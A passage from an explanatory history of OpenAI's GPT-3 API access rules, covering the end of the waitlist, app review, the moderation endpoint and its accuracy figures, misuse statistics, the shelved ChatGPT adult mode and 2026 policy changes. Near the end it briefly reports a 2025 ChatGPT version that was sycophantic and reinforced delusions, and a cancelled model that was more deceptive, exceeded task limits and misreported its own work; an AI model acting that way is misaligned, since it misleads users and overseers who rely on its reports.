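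Some of the press was sceptical at the time. VentureBeat wrote that the improvements did not solve the problem of toxic output, and cited the Middlebury and Georgetown experiments on extremist writing and disinformation. But those experiments came before most of the safeguards and did not test OpenAI's monitoring.

### Business and competition

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the waitlist. It charged for the API, so more developers meant more potential revenue. Axios saw the decision as another step in OpenAI's change from a non-profit research centre into a for-profit company working with Microsoft, and said it should help the business grow. Welinder also gave a safety reason, the practical value of "solving AI safety in practice". A company can wait until it thinks a product is safe enough and then open it to make money, but the prospect of revenue also gives it a reason to reach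 that judgment sooner.

Microsoft was more restrictive with the same technology that month. On 3 November, Microsoft (2021) said its new Azure OpenAI Service, which gave businesses access to GPT-3 through Microsoft's cloud, was available by invitation only. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's responsible AI lead, said in *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* that the company would first invite customers with well-defined uses, partly to see how its safeguards worked in practice. In the same article, Sam Altman said OpenAI had long wanted to scale GPT-3 "as broadly as possible".

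Microsoft's invitation-only launch and OpenAI's removal of its waitlist differed less than they appear to. Microsoft was launching a new service, while OpenAI had seventeen months of experience with its own. Microsoft also invited businesses that planned to put GPT-3 to use, and OpenAI still reviewed products at that stage. The main difference was that only OpenAI let people experiment without an invitation.

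A competitor already offered access without a waitlist. On 11 August 2021, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a language model with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Anyone could sign up and try it immediately, which the company advertised: "Unlike OpenAI's GPT-3, this approach is open to everyone." AI21 Labs limited how much text people could generate during the trial and manually reviewed each application for production-scale use. Three months later, OpenAI adopted much the same arrangement, with open experimentation followed by a review.

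The timing suggests competitive pressure but does not prove it. Adler said that when another developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. He was talking about rules for particular uses and did not mention AI21 Labs or the waitlist.

Competition can also support a safety argument for opening access. If a spammer could get a similar model from AI21 Labs in an afternoon, OpenAI's waitlist was preventing less harm than before while still delaying honest developers. Adler considered this reasoning fair enough in a single case, but warned that companies could keep loosening their safeguards in response to one another until few remained. The argument would have justified ending the waitlist even if OpenAI's own safeguards had not improved, and OpenAI did not use it in the announcement.

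## What became of the safeguards and the claim after 2021

When OpenAI removed the waitlist in November 2021, it kept application review, which required developers to get approval before launching a product. It dropped this requirement within a year.

### The end of application review

At first, according to Packt's *Going live*, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all the developer's colleagues. A developer who passed that number without approval could lose access immediately and without warning.

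OpenAI records the steps that followed in its change log:

- **9 March 2022:** OpenAI reorganised its rules under the name "App Review".
- **7 June 2022:** It sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.
- **25 October 2022:** Developers still had to submit their products, but could launch without waiting for an answer.
- **9 November 2022:** Developers no longer had to register their products at all.

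Three weeks after the last change, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that it offered directly to the public.

OpenAI asked developers registering for the interim stage to submit a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes. They also had to confirm that they followed the rules and sent end-user IDs, which are codes that tell an app's users apart. These codes addressed a weakness that AI Dungeon had exposed, since OpenAI had known who made the game but very little about who played it.

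Developers had mixed feelings about launching first. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the speed. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after release that they had misunderstood the rules.

OpenAI argued that automated and manual monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", in a statement that a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. This is plausible, since monitoring is based on how people use a product rather than on how its developer describes it.

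When OpenAI announced the end of the waitlist, it cited its ability to "review applications before they go live." It dropped that safeguard less than twelve months later, so anyone who had found the safety claim convincing because of it no longer had that reason to believe it. Review could make developers add filters or length limits before launch, whereas monitoring can only detect misuse once it has begun, as with AI Dungeon.

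OpenAI could have tested its argument by comparing how often reviewed and unreviewed products broke the rules. It published no such comparison, and the fifteen days between the last two changes were too few for a useful one.

### The moderation endpoint

OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its content filter with the moderation endpoint, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* in August 2022. A developer's program sends the endpoint a piece of text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The old filter had only labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. With separate scores, the maker of a war game could allow violence and still block sexual content.

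At launch, the endpoint checked for sexual, hateful and violent text and the promotion of self-harm. It was free only for text that passed through OpenAI's API.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explained how they had built the classifier. Harmful text was so rare in customers' traffic that people labelling random samples would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. The researchers therefore worked in rounds:

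1. They took a large random sample of customers' text, masked personal information and scored it with the latest version of the classifier.
2. They picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. People labelled these texts, and the researchers trained a new version on the results.

In an experiment, about 40% of the texts chosen this way belonged to at least one harmful category, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

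The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text usually raises recall and lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

By this measure, customers' text was very useful. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored only 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's own traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled samples from customers raised it to 0.621. The same additions raised the score for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 and then to 0.843. These results are some of the best evidence for OpenAI's view that it had to release its models to learn how to make them safe. They don't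 show that it had to end the waitlist, because tens of thousands of developers were already producing such text before then.

The table below gives AUPRC scores on public text. Markov and colleagues compared the endpoint with Perspective API, an established tool for detecting abusive comments. The last column comes from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers the current version. OpenAI changed some category definitions between versions, so the comparison over time is approximate.

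| Category | Perspective API, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.871 | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | – | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate with threats | – | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | – | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Harassment | 0.390 | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | – | 0.807 | 0.841 |

The 2022 comparison favoured OpenAI because OpenAI's own categories defined the correct answers. Perspective API's categories for sexual content and harassment only roughly matched OpenAI's. Perspective API, the older tool, did better in four of five categories on a set of comments from Jigsaw, its developer. OpenAI's classifier was better at finding hate in two datasets that neither company's categories had shaped. Markov and colleagues gave no scores for OpenAI's previous content filter, so their results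 do not show how much filtering had improved since the waitlist ended.

The classifier's developers acknowledged its faults. An early version had marked the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Extra training reduced such errors, but the word "gay" could still raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score. Deliberate misspellings could also cause it to misclassify text, and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

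The current version of the moderation endpoint dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a 42% improvement on an internal test of 40 languages, and the score for Telugu rose more than sixfold. The new model can also check images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and it flags advice on committing crimes. OpenAI's 2026 document still relies on tests from the 2024 release, although people now use the endpoint with much newer models.

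Developers can now request moderation scores together with a model's response, but the model still generates its text. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocks, partly because even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses something harmful. As with the old filter, a developer who wants harmful text can ignore the result.

The endpoint also has no category for political content, spam or deception, three of the nine types of content OpenAI banned in 2021. In the forum thread *New feature*, a developer complained that OpenAI could ban an account for disinformation or other misuse that the moderation scores do not cover. Since OpenAI stopped reviewing applications, it has had to find that misuse by other means.

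### The missing misuse figures

In March 2022, OpenAI said it might share statistics on safety incidents that year. In its best practices for deploying language models, OpenAI also recommended that developers publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse.

The closest thing to such statistics in 2022 was a table in the moderation paper. Markov and colleagues sampled texts at random from customers' traffic and found that 1.49% were sexual, 0.55% were harassing, 0.48% were violent, 0.17% were hateful and 0.09% concerned self-harm. Sexual content involving minors made up 0.24%.

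These figures are more informative than the "really, really low" rate of misuse that OpenAI mentioned in 2021, but they measure something different. A threat in a crime novel counts as violent text, while a fraudulent email may not fall into any of the categories. The samples were also small, with about 2,000 texts selected in each of three rounds, so the figure for content involving minors is probably based on about fifteen texts. Since the table covers only one period, it cannot show whether misuse rose or fell after the waitlist ended.

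OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misuse in February 2024, more than two years after it removed the GPT-3 API waitlist. The reports describe individual operations that the company has disrupted, which helps outsiders understand how people misuse its models. But outsiders cannot tell from these cases how common misuse is or how much of it OpenAI misses.

Adler made a similar complaint about newer figures in the 2025 essay that DT Next reprinted. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether its safeguards had helped. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

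### Adult content

OpenAI said it had banned adult content in 2021 because its filtering was limited, and it promised to allow more as its filters improved.

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said OpenAI had "mitigated" the mental health problems that had made it cautious. The plan applied to ChatGPT, not the API, but it raised the same question of whether the safeguards were now good enough.

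Adler replied that if OpenAI thought it was ready, it should "prove it". His account of the original ban also differed from OpenAI's. He recalled that the main concern was users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems, rather than erotica itself. A better filter would not have solved that, because recognising a sexual scene does not reveal whether the reader is becoming dependent on the chatbot or is a minor.

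One immediate objection was that OpenAI might fail to keep minors out. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Mark Cuban, who did not see how the company could "age gate successfully enough". OpenAI planned to use software to estimate users' ages. At one point it mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would have let roughly 12 million through. OpenAI answered that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

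OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing, eight researchers and other experts, unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent and some minors to get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead.

The filtering problem of 2021 also persisted. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that models engineers had trained on data including sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.

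OpenAI first planned to launch ChatGPT's Adult Mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to work on what it called a higher priority for more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely and said it would first study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Another reason was that some investors thought the feature offered too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

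In September 2026 the adult-content feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit material, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Protecting minors remained difficult even in a product designed for them. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the product's promised guardrails did not work in tests by the non-profit Common Sense Media.

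OpenAI eventually held the feature back while these problems remained. But Altman had expressed confidence in the safeguards five months earlier, and the company changed its plan only after technical failures and objections from advisers, staff and investors.

### The 2021 bans and the rules of 2026

OpenAI has relaxed its written rules further than the shelving of adult mode would suggest. Its usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 contain no general ban on adult content. They compare with the nine categories of 2021 as follows:

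| Banned content in 2021 | Closest rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hate | Bans on harassment and hate-based violence, but none on hateful text as such |
| Harassment | Ban on threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation |
| Violence | Ban on using the services for terrorism or violence |
| Self-harm | Ban on promoting or facilitating it, but not on depicting it |
| Adult | Bans on sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, sexualising minors and exposing them to sexual content |
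| Political | Ban on campaigning, lobbying and election interference |
| Spam | Ban on spam |
| Deception | Ban on deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation |
| Malware | Ban on malicious or abusive cyber activity |

Since 2021, OpenAI's rules have shifted from mostly describing forbidden text to mostly describing forbidden conduct. In 2021, a novelist who used GPT-3 to write a scene about a suicide would have broken the ban on depicting self-harm, but the same use would probably be within the rules today. To that extent OpenAI kept its promise to allow more, although it has not shown that better filters were the reason.

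OpenAI has also added restrictions. For example, customers may not automate important decisions about matters such as housing, jobs or credit without human review. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material.

### Later judgments of staged access

OpenAI itself published the most detailed assessment of the restricted period, in its March 2022 account of language model misuse. Its eight authors included Adler and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. They wrote that several measures had together helped OpenAI "measure and reduce various types of harms" compared with a more hands-off approach. These included a small initial group of users, pilots of new uses and limits on how much text each customer could generate.

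The authors were judging their own company's work, and they offered no data from a comparable model released more freely. They did not recommend the same approach for every developer or every system. They also acknowledged that what is good for a customer can be bad for everyone else, giving the example of fully automated copywriting, which may help a business but fill the internet with poor text. OpenAI had simplified its rules on copywriting six weeks earlier, though this does not necessarily mean it had loosened them.

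Adler's 2025 essay is much more critical, but it concerns OpenAI's safety claims generally and does not mention the waitlist. His main example is a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released and then withdrew in the spring of 2025 because it reinforced users' delusions. OpenAI admitted that it had not tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although Adler says such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. The November 2021 announcement would also have failed his standard because it included no measurements.

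The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* used Adler's essay to argue for safety laws instead of voluntary promises. It too was about OpenAI's assurances in general. Shevlane's 2022 call for outside regulation or independent standards was aimed more directly at companies that restrict access to their models.

### New gates in 2026

OpenAI restricted access again in 2026, this time for particular models and customers. It initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

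In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of a task and for telling users what it had done.

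Prior approval has returned for some customers too. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds a requirement that "model-access intermediaries", services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly, get OpenAI's review and approval. This doesn't apply to a company that only builds a model into its own product, so a business like Viable, which summarizes customer feedback, could launch today without approval. The new rule covers access passed from one person to another, which is how Liam Porr got around the waitlist.
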